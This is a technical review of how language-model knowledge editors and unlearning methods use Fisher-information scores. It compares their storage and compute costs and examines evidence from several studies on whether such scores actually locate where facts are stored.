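| AlphaEdit | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| MEMIT | 87.1 | 74.5 |
| BetaEdit without the penalty | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| BetaEdit with a fixed projector | 0.0 | 96.2 |
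| BetaEdit | 89.0 | 96.6 |

MEMIT's penalty worked far better than AlphaEdit's projector on Llama-3-8B, which supports Yang and colleagues' emphasis on regularization, but the projector worked better on GPT-J. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT had also fallen to zero, while BetaEdit still reached 73.2 percent. A projector can therefore be useful, but on some models it needs both a penalty and regular updates.

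### Hard limits and soft penalties

A hard projection blocks changes along chosen directions, as a mask blocks changes to single weights, while a soft penalty allows changes in every direction but penalizes steep ones more. For example, suppose an edit has to raise a target's logit by 1 and can use three directions with curvatures of 1, 0.04 and 0.01. Moving one unit along each direction raises the logit by 1, 1 and 0.1, respectively. The projections below use the shortest allowed change, and the penalty minimizes the estimated harm.

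| Rule | Move along curvature 1 | Along 0.04 | Along 0.01 | Estimated KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.129 |
| Forbid the steepest | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Forbid the two steepest | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.500 |
| Soft penalty | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.019 |

The projection does almost as well as the penalty when the cutoff is good, but a cutoff that is too strict does more harm than no protection at all. The weights then have to move a long way in a direction that barely affects the target. If training stops before they have moved that far, the edit fails instead, which may be what happened to CrispEdit at γ = 0.99. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same problem in AlphaEdit, where projection weakens an edit if its key overlaps strongly with the protected keys.

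Xiao and colleagues express the role of distance as a bound. If κ is the highest curvature that a projection allows in a layer, the estimated harm from that layer is at most

½ κ ‖D‖²

Forbidding steep directions lowers κ but does not limit the size of D, which depends on the learning rate and the length of training. The bound also relies on the K-FAC approximation and on the changes being small. In the experiments, the measured KL divergence was on a larger scale than the quadratic estimate, although the two rose and fell together. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing settings than as a guarantee.

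Ikram and colleagues prefer a hard constraint because a soft penalty needs tuning and because evaluating the loss on a large reference set at every step takes a lot of compute. A quadratic penalty like FisherEdit's avoids this repeated evaluation because it needs the reference data only once. Both approaches need tuning, though, since CrispEdit's best γ also varied between data sets.

Yang and colleagues argue that hard projections, including CrispEdit's, can remove information the edit needs. But neither they nor Ikram and colleagues compared FisherEdit with CrispEdit. The two methods also differ in which layers they edit and whether they account for interactions between weights, so their separate results can't show whether a hard limit or a soft penalty is better.

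A fairer test would replace FisherEdit's diagonal penalty with the K-FAC one, ½ tr(S D A Dᵀ), used as a soft penalty. The problem would still have a direct solution, because rotating the rows of D into the eigenvectors of S splits it into separate rows, each with MEMIT's penalty multiplied by one eigenvalue of S. Such an editor would give stronger protection to output directions that affect the model's predictions more, without completely forbidding changes in any direction.

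## Memory and computing cost across many layers

A K-FAC penalty would need nearly four times the storage of FisherEdit's diagonal. It would need only 8 percent more than MEMIT's penalty, because that penalty already uses the larger of K-FAC's two matrices.

### Storage for Llama-3-8B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an 8-billion-weight model with 32 layers, token vectors of 4,096 entries, and feed-forward blocks that widen each vector to 14,336 entries. Each down-projection matrix therefore has 4,096 × 14,336, or about 58.7 million weights. The table shows the storage these matrices require, at 4 bytes per number for everything except the mask. One GB is a billion bytes, and one petabyte (PB) is a million GB.

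| What the editor stores | One layer | Five layers | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fisher matrix for each layer | 13.8 PB | 69 PB | 441 PB |
| Diagonal | 0.23 GB | 1.2 GB | 7.5 GB |
| K-FAC's two factors | 0.89 GB | 4.4 GB | 28 GB |
| AlphaEdit's projector | 0.82 GB | 4.1 GB | 26 GB |
| Mask with one bit per weight | 0.007 GB | 0.04 GB | 0.23 GB |

The full matrix is symmetric, so half the entries would be enough, but that is still almost 7 PB per layer.

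For a matrix with d rows and m columns, the diagonal has dm numbers and K-FAC's factors have m² + d². The ratio between them is

m/d + d/m

which is 3.8 for this shape. It is 2 for a square matrix and never lower, so K-FAC saves space only in comparison with the full matrix. The factors are symmetric too, and storing half of each would bring the ratio down to 1.9. The input factor A accounts for 92 percent of the total, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit already compute a matrix of that size from their keys. The output factor S adds only 0.07 GB per layer.

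Scoring every weight in the model with the diagonal of the Fisher matrix would take about 32 GB. This estimate uses the count of 8.03 billion weights that *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists for Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same dimensions. K-FAC would take about 92 GB for all the attention and feed-forward matrices, even if matrices with the same input vector shared a factor. In the 405-billion-weight Llama, the down-projections alone would take 440 GB with the diagonal or 1,560 GB with K-FAC.

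### Projectors and past edits

CrispEdit's projector would be as large as the full Fisher matrix if written out as a matrix. Ikram and colleagues avoid this by storing the eigenvectors of the two factors, which take 0.89 GB per layer, and a mask over their 58.7 million combinations. An editor could also recompute the mask when needed from the 18,432 eigenvalues. After computing the eigenvectors, an editor can discard the factors unless more edits will follow. CrispEdit-Seq updates the factors after every batch, so it needs to store both the factors and the eigenvectors, which take about 8.9 GB for five layers.

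AlphaEdit's projector could be much smaller than in the table, because it removes only a few dozen of the 14,336 directions. If the columns of V are the removed directions, then

P = I − VVᵀ

and storing V is enough. With 50 directions, V takes 3 MB instead of 822 MB. The saving shrinks as the cutoff becomes stricter and V gains columns.

Editors that make many batches of edits also need a record of the earlier ones. FisherEdit keeps every past key, which takes 57 KB per edit in each layer. Across five layers, the keys take 0.29 GB after 1,000 edits and 2.9 GB after 10,000. AlphaEdit's equation needs only the sum K_pK_pᵀ, which takes 0.82 GB per layer however many edits there are. Storing the individual keys takes less space until the number of edits exceeds 14,336, the length of a key.

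### Peak memory

While an editor computes scores, the graphics card (GPU) must also hold the model, the current gradients and the activations that the backward pass uses. The gradient of a weight matrix is the same size as its Fisher diagonal. The memory needed for activations depends on the length of the prompt and how many layers the backward pass covers.

FisherEdit edits layers 4 to 8, so its backward pass runs from the output down to layer 4 and needs activations from 28 layers. Storing just one 14,336-entry vector per token for each of these layers takes 0.8 GB in total for a 500-token prompt, and in practice each layer stores several. CrispEdit edits layers 19 to 23, so it needs activations from fewer than half as many layers. MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute their key statistics without a backward pass.

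Yang and colleagues measured peak memory use of 34.94 GiB for FisherEdit and 35.19 GiB for AlphaEdit (one GiB is 1.07 GB). They ran both methods in 32-bit precision, so the model's weights account for about 29.9 GiB of each total. The similar totals are therefore weak evidence of how much memory the scores need.

By the tenth batch of 100 edits, FisherEdit has a separate 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for each of the 4,096 rows of a down-projection. Holding all of these at once would take 16 GB, but only 5 GiB of memory remains, so the program presumably solves the equations for smaller groups of rows.

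FiDAL, which chooses a matrix for each fact, adds several gigabytes to peak memory even though its scores take up little space. Xu and colleagues report that it raised peak memory on Llama-3-8B from 44.3 to 48.0 GB with AlphaEdit and from 56.4 to 60.1 GB with UnKE. Across three models, the increase was 3.3 to 4.1 GB. FiDAL trains only 18,432 numbers per matrix, or about 7 MB for all the feed-forward matrices in Llama, so most of the increase probably comes from running the backward pass through the whole model and from temporary copies of the adjusted weights.

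### Preparation time

FisherEdit needs one backward pass per example to estimate the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. Yang and colleagues compared its running time with AlphaEdit's on a single RTX 6000 Ada GPU.

| Phase | AlphaEdit | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 648 min | 17.7 min |
| Each 100 edits | 195.7 s | 213.0 s |
| Preparation plus 1,000 edits | 680.4 min | 53.4 min |

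FisherEdit's preparation is faster because it uses 1,000 exam questions, while AlphaEdit uses 100,000 Wikipedia samples and then has to find eigenvectors. FisherEdit is slower per example, taking about 1.1 seconds compared with AlphaEdit's 0.4.

Both methods could probably manage with less data. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) reports that MEMIT computes its statistics on keys from 44 million tokens, which usually takes tens of hours for several layers. To make the matrix invertible, MEMIT needs only about as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 6,400 for GPT2-XL and, by the same rule, would be 14,336 for Llama-3-8B. However, an invertible matrix can still be a poor summary of ordinary text, and AlphaEdit also needs eigenvalues accurate enough to compare with its cutoff. FisherEdit worked nearly as well with 50 questions as with 1,000, and at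 the measured rate 50 would take about a minute.

An editing method needs preparation only once per model. After that, AlphaEdit is slightly faster than FisherEdit, because FisherEdit solves a separate equation for each row, which adds 17 seconds per 100 edits.

### Editing time

For editors in the MEMIT family, most of the remaining time probably goes into finding the new output vector for each fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports that finding these vectors for 10,000 edits to GPT-J took 6.5 hours, and changing the weights took another 0.9 hours. Computing the scores faster can't shorten this search.

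CrispEdit needs no such search because it fine-tunes directly on batches of 32 edits. With the K-FAC factors already computed, 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B took 3.3 to 6.5 minutes, depending on the data set, compared with 6 to 7.6 hours for AlphaEdit. Fine-tuning without projection took 4.2 to 5.2 minutes, so the projection adds little time, and CrispEdit's speed comes from fine-tuning in batches.

The sequential version took 35 to 44 minutes. On the ZsRE questions, it took 44 minutes, compared with 9 for sequential fine-tuning without projection. Most of the extra time probably went to estimating new factors and finding their eigenvectors after each batch of 100.

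FiDAL added 0.10 to 0.13 hours per 100 facts, or about 4 seconds per fact. On Llama-3-8B, the total time rose from 0.50 to 0.62 hours with UnKE and from 9.50 to 9.62 hours with AlphaEdit. The AlphaEdit total is close to the 10.8 hours that Yang and colleagues measured for preparation alone, so most of it may be preparation.

These times seem to omit the preparation of extra projectors. When FiDAL chooses a layer for each fact, AlphaEdit needs a projector for every matrix that might be selected, which means 26 GB for all the down-projections instead of 4.1 GB for the usual five. Preparing the extra projectors should take hours, yet the reported increase is the same as for UnKE, which doesn't use projectors.

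### Fewer or coarser scores

The easiest way to save memory is to score fewer layers, as FisherEdit and CrispEdit do, but the editor then can't discover whether an unscored layer would have been a better choice. Han and colleagues, who use K-FAC to recognize which task a batch of text belongs to, found that the choice of layers made little difference and that the number of samples and eigenvectors mattered more. Because recognizing a task is easier than editing a fact, their result doesn't show that the choice of layers is unimportant for editing.

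Another option is to give each group of weights a single score. One score per neuron takes 57 KB for a down-projection, and one score per matrix takes 4 bytes. But Fisher information can vary greatly among the weights in a group. In layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, 1 percent of the weights account for more than half of the total.

A compromise is to store one number per row and one per column and multiply them:

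Fᵢⱼ ≈ SᵢᵢAⱼⱼ

Here Sᵢᵢ is the average squared gradient of output i, and Aⱼⱼ is the average squared activation of input j. These 18,432 numbers take 74 KB instead of 235 MB, and an editor could put them into FisherEdit's equation without changing anything else. They are the diagonal of the K-FAC matrix, so they also don't capture how activations and gradients are related on the same text.

### Low-rank versions of K-FAC

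An editor can also keep only the leading eigenvectors of each factor. Han and colleagues kept eight per factor when they compared tasks on T5-base. Storing eight per factor for Llama's down-projection would take 0.6 MB, about 1,500 times less than the full factors. The editor could then protect the steepest directions but not rank the others.

The usual calculation still needs the full factors to find their eigenvectors, so peak memory falls less than storage does. Han and colleagues acknowledge the extra memory and suggest updating the factors as data arrive, storing them at lower precision, or approximating the leading eigenvectors with randomized methods.

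Some training algorithms store or send a single vector in place of each factor. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes MKOR, which sends these vectors between machines, and Eva, which keeps only the latest vector. For the input factor of a down-projection, one vector takes 57 KB, while the whole factor takes 822 MB.

Storing only the average of the reference inputs may not give an editor enough information. Suppose the reference inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). Changing the weights by (1, −1) has no effect on the output for the average, but it shifts the outputs for the two reference inputs by +1 and −1.

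*Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) takes the opposite approach and spends more memory to capture more of the matrix. Designed for compressing models, it approximates the Fisher matrix with a sum of Kronecker products:

F ≈ σ₁ U₁ ⊗ V₁ + … + σᵣ Uᵣ ⊗ Vᵣ

The sum is exact with enough terms, but the method keeps only the r largest. It works directly with each batch's gradient matrix, so it never builds the full matrix. It then replaces the sum's diagonal with the exact diagonal. For Llama's down-projection, three terms and a diagonal would take 2.9 GB per layer, about three times as much as K-FAC.

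Replacing the diagonal could cause trouble if an editor used the result as a penalty. Suppose two weights have exact diagonal entries of 1, but the shortened sum gives 1.2 for their interaction. The estimated cost of changing them by (1, −1) is then

½(1 + 1 − 2.4) = −0.2

A true Fisher cost is never negative, and a negative penalty would encourage the editor to make that change as large as possible.

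### Fewer bits

Storing scores in 16 bits instead of 32 halves their size but introduces rounding errors. In the common float16 format, the square of a gradient of 0.0001 rounds to zero, and FisherEdit would then treat the weight as free to change. The bfloat16 format can represent much smaller numbers but has only two or three significant digits. If a program adds up a thousand equal squared gradients in bfloat16, the total stops growing at 256 times the value of one squared gradient, because each further addition is too small to change the rounded total. Adding in 32 bits and converting the final total to 16 is safer. The MEMIT experiments on the larger model GPT-NeoX did the reverse, collecting key statistics in 16 bits and storing them in 32.

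A mask needs only one bit per weight, but many programs use a whole byte or more. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion weights so that different groups of texts changed different weights. Separate masks would have taken too much memory and too long to move, so they packed up to 32 masks into one 32-bit number per weight. At one byte per entry, 32 masks for 7 billion weights would take 224 GB, while the packed version takes 28 GB. If a mask selects fewer than one weight in 32, a list of positions takes even less memory.

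A mask doesn't record how much more important one weight is than another, but an editor can keep some of that information by also storing the scores of the selected weights. For the top 10 percent of a down-projection's weights, which preserved about 60 percent of FisherEdit's gain in specificity, the mask and scores take 31 MB instead of 235 MB.

### Running averages and offloading

Storing separate scores for every batch of edits would use more memory with each batch. CrispEdit-Seq keeps memory use constant by averaging new factors into the old ones, but this makes it hard to remove one edit's contribution if an editor later wants to withdraw that edit.

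Updating the average also takes time. When Yang and colleagues updated FisherEdit's diagonal after every batch, each 100 edits took about 95 seconds (roughly 45 percent) longer, and the results were slightly worse.

Offloading means keeping the scores in the computer's main memory or on disk and moving them to the GPU one layer at a time. It loses no information, and it adds little time with FisherEdit, which uses each layer's diagonal once per batch. At 25 GB per second, a typical speed between main memory and a GPU, moving one diagonal takes about a hundredth of a second. CrispEdit uses its eigenvectors at every training step, so moving them for five layers would add almost 0.2 seconds to each step.

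## Whether the scores find where knowledge is stored

Computing and storing scores is only worthwhile if they lead to better edits than a random choice of weights would. The case for expecting this is the argument behind locate-then-edit, which has three premises:

1. A model keeps each piece of knowledge in a small share of its weights.
2. A score can identify those weights.
3. Changing those weights works better than changing others.

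Jia and colleagues, who developed WAGLE, argue that effective unlearning needs "a sense of locality", meaning that an editor should find the weights that are crucial for forgetting but matter little for anything else. A score that fails to identify those weights could still help an editor choose which weights to protect from changes.

To argue that the scores find where knowledge is stored, researchers have usually edited the weights that a score picked and reported that the edit worked. Hase and colleagues object that the edit might have worked elsewhere too. A proper test would compare the result with edits to other weights, or use a model in which someone has planted the knowledge in known weights.

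### How concentrated a memory is

Deletion experiments give the best evidence that a small part of a model can store a memorized passage. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) collected about 500 passages that the language model Pythia-6.9B had memorized. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 48 almost word for word. For each passage, they searched for the feed-forward neurons that mattered most and switched off the top 0.5 percent in each layer. With their best search method, the model then got 57.7 percent of the passage's tokens wrong on average.

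In this model, 0.5 percent still comes to about 2,500 neurons for a passage of 48 tokens, and each neuron has 4,096 weights in the down-projection. Switching the neurons off also damaged the model's memory of other passages, whichever method had chosen them, so the neurons important to a passage were not specific to it.

Facts don't seem to share one location either. Hase and colleagues ran causal tracing on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, the effect was strongest in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 where ROME and MEMIT make their edits. Chen and colleagues found that most facts in Llama-3-8B have no consistent set of neurons across paraphrases, which is also evidence against a compact store.

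While building LACUNA, the test bed in which different groups of texts change different weights, Boglioni and colleagues tried to make models memorize personal details of invented people, using only a small random share of the weights for each group of about 200 people. The models memorized enough to be useful when that share was 5 percent, but not when it was 1 or 2 percent. Ordinary training isn't limited to a random selection of weights, so it might need fewer, but the result doesn't support the idea that a few thousand weights are enough.

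A small share of a model's weights can be necessary for a memory without being used only for that memory. An editor needs weights that meet both conditions, because changing weights that also serve other memories causes side effects.

### Planting a sentence and searching for it

Checking whether a score identifies the right weights requires knowing which weights those are. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences that were not in their models' training data, each defining something that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they chose 1 percent of a model's feed-forward neurons at random and trained only those neurons' columns of the down-projection until the model had memorized the sentence. They then used several methods to select 1 percent of the neurons in each layer. The table shows what percentage of the trained neurons each method found.

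| Method | GPT-2 (124 million weights) | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 49.5 | 29.7 | 36.8 |
| Deleting each neuron in turn | 24.9 | 4.1 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 12.8 |
| Activation times column length | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The learned mask comes from research on shrinking networks. It gives each neuron a multiplier, then trains the multipliers to keep the loss on the sentence low while pushing as many as possible to zero.

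Every method did better than chance, but integrated gradients, the score behind knowledge neurons, found only 12.8 percent of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B where Chang and colleagues had planted a sentence. It selected as many neurons as they had used, so about 87 percent of those it selected were wrong. Smaller targets were easier to find. When they planted each sentence in 0.1 percent of the neurons and selected 0.1 percent, integrated gradients found 29.3 percent of the targets and the learned mask found 46.4 percent.

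Deleting each neuron in turn measures the effect of a single deletion exactly, yet on GPT-2 XL it did no better than integrated gradients. Errors in the gradient approximation therefore can't explain the misses on that model. More likely, many neurons work together, so the effect of deleting just one isn't very informative. The learned mask adjusts all the neurons jointly, which may be why it did best.

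This test probably overstates how well the scores locate knowledge, since each model learned only one sentence while the chosen neurons were changing. None of the methods used Fisher information.

### Personal data in known weights

LACUNA makes the search harder. Boglioni and colleagues further trained two OLMo language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights, which made up most of the model. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. They designated three groups to forget and three to retain, so the information to forget was in 15 percent of the eligible weights. They then tried to remove one kind of detail at a time, such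 as email addresses, for 100 people.

They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changed the down-projections of layers 4 to 8. MemFlex chose modules by comparing gradients. SimNPO, a version of negative preference optimization, trained all the weights without trying to locate anything. They also built an oracle that was given the list of planted weights and used gradient difference to change only those.

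To measure precision, they scored each weight by how much unlearning had changed it and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight scores higher than a randomly chosen other weight. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5. They tried several versions of the score, including some that checked whether a change reversed the original training, and reported the most favourable one for each method. The table gives results for email addresses in the 1-billion-weight model.

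| Method | AUC | Tokens still right, data to forget | Tokens right, data to retain | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 |

The pattern was the same for phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers, and in the larger model. No existing method scored above 0.516.

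The oracle can change only planted weights, so it is bound to score well and its AUC is not a finding. Changing 83 percent of the planted weights and leaving all other weights unchanged would alone give an AUC of 0.915, since ties count as half.

The scores near 0.5 are also weaker evidence than they seem. SimNPO isn't designed to find the planted weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex choose whole matrices or modules, and the planted weights make up about 15 percent of every eligible matrix, so no choice of matrices could do better than chance. Precision was no better when Boglioni and colleagues measured it only within the components that these two methods can change. But they didn't test any method that ranks individual weights, whether by Fisher information, gradient ratio or WAGLE's score. LACUNA therefore shows that unlearning can succeed without specifically changing the planted weights, but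 it leaves open whether a Fisher score could find them.

### Why scattered weights are hard to find

A Fisher score will probably also be unreliable for finding where knowledge is stored, because two weights can have the same gradient even if training changed only one of them. Suppose a logit is w₁ + w₂, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −4 after pretraining. Training on a secret is then restricted to w₁, which rises to 3.1. The logit's gradient is 1 for both weights, so their Fisher values are equal. Gradient times weight gives 3.1 for w₁ and −4 for w₂, so ranking by size puts w₂ first, although training on the secret changed only w₁.

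No other score computed from the final model could do better, because training would have produced the same model if w₂ had started at −4.1 and only w₂ had changed. In this example, the location of the secret depends on how the weights changed during training, which cannot be determined from the final model.

The gradient of a single weight in a down-projection is the product of the neuron's activation and the output's sensitivity, and neither shows whether training changed that weight. The weight's value does reflect the change, but the change is usually small relative to the earlier value. When Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize planted weights, it achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.485, against 0.438 for guessing.

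Whole neurons are easier to find than individual weights. Training shifts every weight in a planted column in the direction that makes the sentence more likely. When an activation-based score sums the effects over the column, these small shifts add up, while the effects of the weights' earlier values partly cancel. This may be why integrated gradients found some of Chang and colleagues' planted neurons.

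An editor usually has only the finished model. If a developer has kept a copy from before the model learned the material, comparing the two sets of weights could be more informative than any score in this report, although ordinary training changes nearly every weight for many reasons at once.

### Tracing and the success of edits

Even if a score did identify the right weights, they might not be the best ones to edit. Hase and colleagues were the first to challenge this assumption directly. They edited each of their 652 facts at nine different layers of GPT-J, one at a time, and compared the results with the tracing effect of the same fact at the same layer. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

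(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised the probability as far as it could go.

If editing works best where a fact is, the score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in ROME's success each factor explained:

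| Factors used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

A weakness of this result is that ROME almost always succeeded. Its average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation was probably between the last layer and the rest, leaving little for tracing to explain.

Their other experiments are less exposed to this problem. They also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and tried editing tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already knew. In one task, they trained the model to give the right answer even when noise disrupted the subject's name, which is close to what causal tracing does. Across these combinations, the layer alone explained 58.5 percent of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added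 at most 3.2 points. The result also held on GPT-2 XL, on a second data set, and when they measured the edits' effects on paraphrases or neighbouring facts instead.

This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer for each fact. But it doesn't directly test scores for single weights, since a weight could matter for storing a fact even if tracing doesn't identify its layer.

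### Unlearning in the true weights and in random ones

A score may perform badly because it selects the wrong weights or, more basically, because changing the weights that store the knowledge offers no advantage. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) separated these two possibilities in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*.

They first tested existing scores. They used each score to select 10 percent of the neurons in two models, then trained only those neurons' down-projection weights to forget a tenth of TOFU's fictional authors. For comparison, they repeated the training on a random 10 percent of neurons. A method can look good simply by forgetting less and retaining more, so they blended the original and unlearned weights in different proportions and measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention across the blends. In the table, "trade-off" is the area under the resulting curve.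 "Forget quality" is TOFU's own measure, taken when the model had lost 5 percent of its general usefulness. Higher is better for both, which for forget quality means closer to zero.

| Neurons trained | Llama-3.1-8B trade-off | Llama-3.1-8B forget quality | OLMo-2-7B trade-off | OLMo-2-7B forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Highest activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
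| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random neurons did best in every column. The comparison is a little unfair to WAGLE and MemFlex, because Lee and colleagues had to adapt both to score neurons. They therefore also ran WAGLE as designed on Llama, training the 80 percent of individual weights it scored highest. Training a random 80 percent did slightly better on the trade-off (0.536 against 0.532) and clearly better on forget quality (−11.40 against −13.54). But any two selections of 80 percent share at least three-quarters of their weights, so this test can provide little evidence about which weights matter.

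For the more basic question, they planted the knowledge themselves:

1. Train the whole model on the authors to retain. The result is what perfect unlearning should restore.
2. Choose 10 percent of the neurons at random and train only their down-projection weights on the authors to forget.
3. Unlearn those authors by changing either the same weights or an equal number of weights belonging to other, randomly chosen neurons.

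The experiment used four unlearning methods on two models, with five runs each. If location mattered, changing the true weights should have worked clearly better than changing the random weights. It gave the better average in 9 of the 16 comparisons and the worse average in the other 7. No difference was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.31.

They also considered whether the unlearning methods caused this result, since all of them use an indirect objective instead of targeting the original weights. To test this, they trained the selected weights to reproduce, layer by layer, the feed-forward outputs of the model from step 1. Training the random weights reproduced these outputs about as well as training the true ones.

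The lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the two choices work equally well. With negative preference optimization on Llama, for example, average forget quality was −8.56 for the true weights and −9.45 for the random ones, and five runs are too few to rule out a real gap of that size. The knowledge was also planted artificially. Even so, computing a score is worthwhile only if it brings a noticeable benefit, and here even a perfect score would not have done so.

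### Saliency, Fisher and random masks

The most direct comparison between a Fisher mask and a random mask comes from an image classifier, not a language model. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) studied SalUn, a popular unlearning method, in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. SalUn selects the weights with the largest gradients on the data to forget, then trains them so that the classifier gives random wrong labels to that data and keeps the right labels for everything else.

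The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to forget one class of images at a time, varying only which weights could change. Every version stopped recognizing the class, so they tested whether information about it remained inside the network. They averaged the network's internal vectors for five images of the forgotten class and checked what percentage of the class's other images lay closest to that average. The table shows these percentages for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets.

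| Weights trained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Half with the largest gradients (SalUn) | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Half with the highest diagonal Fisher | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Random half | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| All | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Network retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of mask made no practical difference. Habbati and colleagues used an equivalence test, which provides stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, and confirmed that the results were within 5 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, the same measure was too noisy to settle most of the comparisons, but a simple classifier trained on the internal vectors gave equivalent results for all the masks on both image sets.

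They explain this partly by where the gradients were concentrated. Before any mask was applied, the last two of the network's four stages and its output layer held about 92 percent of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81 percent on CIFAR-100, so any mask that leaves half of those weights free allows much the same update. The Fisher and saliency masks also had 91 percent of their weights in common on CIFAR-10 and 97 percent on CIFAR-100. Their overlap, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either, was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.33 for two random halves.

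Habbati and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that SalUn selects largely the same weights whichever class it has to forget. Masks for two different classes shared about 57 percent of their weights, only slightly more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The masks differed considerably between classes, but using the mask for the class being forgotten still didn't help.

They then froze the last stage and the output layer, leaving only the earlier weights to change. The network still stopped recognizing the class almost completely, so forgetting doesn't depend on changing the late layers, where the gradient is concentrated. But on CIFAR-100, 59.0 percent of the forgotten class could be recovered from the internal vectors, compared with 25.5 percent for SalUn. Choosing between early and late layers therefore affected what remained inside the network, unlike choosing individual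 weights.

None of the masks erased much. Before unlearning, 94.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 class could be recovered, and afterward more than 90 percent still could be with every mask. When the training itself leaves the information in place, comparing masks is unlikely to reveal an advantage for any of them. Transformers may also spread their gradients differently, so the 92 percent figure may not apply to them.

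### Where the right location seemed to help

LACUNA's relearning test is the main evidence on the other side. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues trained each model to answer questions about a separate group of invented people, then asked for the forgotten details of the original 100. They made 200 attempts and counted a person's details as leaked if the right answer appeared at least once.

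Many of the email addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that changing the right weights erases information that other methods only hide. In the 7-billion-weight model, the oracle also did far less collateral damage than SimNPO. MMLU accuracy fell by 25 to 31 points with SimNPO, depending on the type of detail, and by no more than 1.5 with the oracle.

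The relearning result is less consistent for other details. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, although its changes were barely more precise than chance. In the larger model, no phone numbers leaked after MemFlex. That model leaked much less overall, and Boglioni and colleagues aren't sure whether it had forgotten more or the attack was too weak.

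A more serious problem is that the oracle's advantages over its rivals may not come from having the true weights, because it also used a different loss and changed far fewer weights than SimNPO. Boglioni and colleagues don't report a test of the oracle's loss on an equal number of random weights, the comparison Lee and colleagues made, so one can't tell how much of the benefit came from the location. MemFlex's results suggest that at least the MMLU advantage didn't come from the location. Its changes were placed no better than chance, yet on the larger model it never lowered MMLU by more than 1.5 points either.

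LACUNA also gives the oracle an advantage that an editor of a real model wouldn't have. Information about the people to forget and the people to retain is stored in separate weights, so the oracle can change the first group's weights without changing the second's. In Chang and colleagues' deletion test, which used passages the model had learned naturally, the important neurons also contributed to other memories.

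Some evidence that location matters comes from work that didn't rely on automatic scores. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) studies facts such as which sport an athlete plays. It distinguishes the feed-forward layers that look up a fact and add it to the token's vector from the later components that extract it to produce an answer. It located the lookup layers using simple classifiers trained to predict the sport from the vectors at each layer. Causal tracing and attribution patching select components by their effect on the answer, so they can pick the extraction step instead. Editing that step would leave the fact in the vector, where other components might still extract it. *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that unlearning restricted to components with particular roles in recalling facts held up better against relearning and changes in question format than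 unrestricted unlearning, and had fewer side effects. As with LACUNA, this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the chosen location from the benefit of changing fewer weights.

### How both sets of results can be true

Most of the apparent conflict disappears if changing an answer is treated as a separate aim from removing the information behind it. Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues measured what models did straight after an edit, and by that measure many locations work equally well. In LACUNA, SimNPO likewise removed most of the email addresses without concentrating on the planted weights. Boglioni and colleagues claim an advantage for editing the right location, but it appears mainly when the model is trained again.

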